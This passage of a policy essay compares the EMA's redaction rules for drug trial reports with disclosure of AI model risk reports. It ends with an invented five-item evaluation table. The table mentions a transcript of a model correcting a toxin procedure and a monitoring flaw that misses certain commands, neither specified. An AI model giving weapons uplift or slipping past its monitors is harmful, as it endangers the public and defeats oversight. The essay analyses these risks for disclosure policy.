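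A template would also make it harder for developers to avoid a rule about redactions by writing a vague summary. If a developer had to fill in a table of results, a missing figure would be visible and would need an explanation. Morten and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without such details. Facebook's public library of political advertisements relies partly on software to detect them, but the company does not explain how the software classifies ads, so whole topics could be missing without researchers noticing.

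### Staff to do the work

The EMA's long suspension of Policy 0070 showed how much publication depends on staff. Morten and colleagues likewise conclude from the American experience that a data-sharing law achieves little without institutions to carry it out. They want those institutions to have secure public funding, because companies can otherwise influence which research takes place. In their view, industry-funded data-sharing schemes failed to produce useful research or to curb the drug industry's worst excesses.

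AI has few institutions of this kind. Anthropic says in its policy that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing its risk reports, and it calls its own arrangements an experiment. Margoni and King warn that limited administrative capacity could also hold back the AI Office.

An AI risk report is tiny compared with an average drug application, so a small team could check every redaction. Checking whether the evidence is sound takes more resources, because reviewers may need access to the model, enough computing power to repeat the tests, and specialists in subjects such as virology or network security. Developers want to hire many of the same specialists. Gauci suggests a levy on developers to fund secure inspection facilities. Such a levy could also help pay for these reviews if an independent body decided how to spend the money.

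Money and staff are also safer if the law requires the work, because an institution can suspend a voluntary scheme, as the EMA did.

### Information that is dangerous whoever owns it

None of these lessons solves the problem of evidence that could help someone cause serious harm. The EMA asks whether information is already public and whether disclosing it would hurt the company. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a weapon may have no commercial value, but disclosing it could hurt other people, and neither of the EMA's questions covers that harm.

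The public interest also favours publication less clearly for AI evidence than for drug evidence. In a dispute about a drug, it nearly always favours publication, because doctors and patients need to know about side effects. Readers of an AI evaluation also need to know that a model can help with a weapon, but the details that would prove it may be the same ones that an attacker needs. A rule that public health always comes before commercial interests would settle many arguments about drug reports, but not whether to publish those details.

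The EMA refuses to protect information that a reader could find or infer from public sources, but that rule does not suit AI evidence about weapons. The steps for making a weapon may all be in the scientific literature, and a model may still make them more dangerous by collecting them in one place and correcting the mistakes. PTC's argument that information is worth more collected than in separate pieces is much more plausible for dangerous instructions than it was for a trial report.

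Developers and legislators already treat safety as a separate ground for redaction. Anthropic's policy lists public safety, intellectual property, legal duties and personal privacy as separate grounds. The separation matters because the grounds need different evidence and different reviewers. A company can show commercial harm by describing its competitors. To show danger, it has to explain how much the passage would add to what an attacker could already find, and only someone who understands the weapon can check that explanation.

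Redactions for safety resemble the blue boxes in drug reports, which protect patients, more than the black ones. Both are meant to protect people outside the company, nobody can undo a mistaken disclosure, and the reviewer has to imagine what a determined attacker would do. Both also give the company a respectable reason to remove too much. Many drug companies redacted entire case narratives, and a developer could similarly withhold a whole test when only one answer in it was dangerous.

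Drug companies' method of measuring risk does not carry over to AI evidence. A drug company can estimate the risk that a trial participant will be identified by counting the participants who share the same details, but nobody can calculate in this way how likely a paragraph is to help someone make a weapon. A reviewer would have to rely on judgement, which makes it more important to record the reasons and to have someone other than the developer make the decision.

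A data use agreement also offers less protection for AI evidence. A drug company can sue a researcher who passes on its data and win damages, but suing a reader who leaks instructions for a weapon will not make the instructions secret again. An agreement might still be suitable for transcripts that contain nothing dangerous, but the most dangerous ones should go only to a few reviewers with security clearance.

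### An invented evaluation report

The example below applies the EMA's two conditions to five items in an invented report by a developer that tested a new model before releasing it.

| Item in the report | Is it non-public? | Would disclosure harm a legitimate economic interest? | Result under the EMA's conditions | Could it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model beat eight out of ten specialists in a test of laboratory problem-solving | Yes | No. Customers might be put off, but that does not count | Publish | Very little |
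| 2. The testers used published software and allowed five attempts per question | No, because other laboratories commonly do the same | No | Publish | Very little |
| 3. The developer removed hazardous texts from the training data with a new filter, and the report gives its settings | Yes | Yes, if a competitor could copy the filter and save months of work | Redact the settings | Possibly, if they show what the filter misses |
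| 4. A transcript shows the model correcting a mistake in a procedure for making a toxin | Yes | No | Publish | Yes, seriously |
| 5. The software that monitors the model overlooks commands in a certain format, and the developer has not fixed it | Yes | Doubtful. The main commercial harm is embarrassment | Probably publish | Yes, until the developer fixes it |

The conditions produce sensible results for the first three items. For the filter, the developer would redact only the settings, explain what is new about them, and publish what the filter does and how well it works.

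The same conditions would lead to publishing text about the toxin and the monitoring flaw that could help an attacker. If safety were a separate ground for redaction, the developer could withhold the toxin transcripts and still publish the finding, for example that the model corrected a serious mistake in 3 out of 40 attempts. A reviewer with the right expertise would read the transcripts and confirm the count. The developer could also disclose immediately that its monitoring software misses some commands and how serious the flaw is, then add the details after fixing it.

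The developer might use the safety ground for the first item too, arguing that attackers could learn from a high score which model to use. This argument is weak if anyone can try the model, because attackers could find out for themselves. It is stronger if only the company's staff can use the model, because the score might encourage someone to steal it. Even then, the public has a strong interest in knowing that such a model exists, and the reviewer would have to decide whether a less precise result would be enough.
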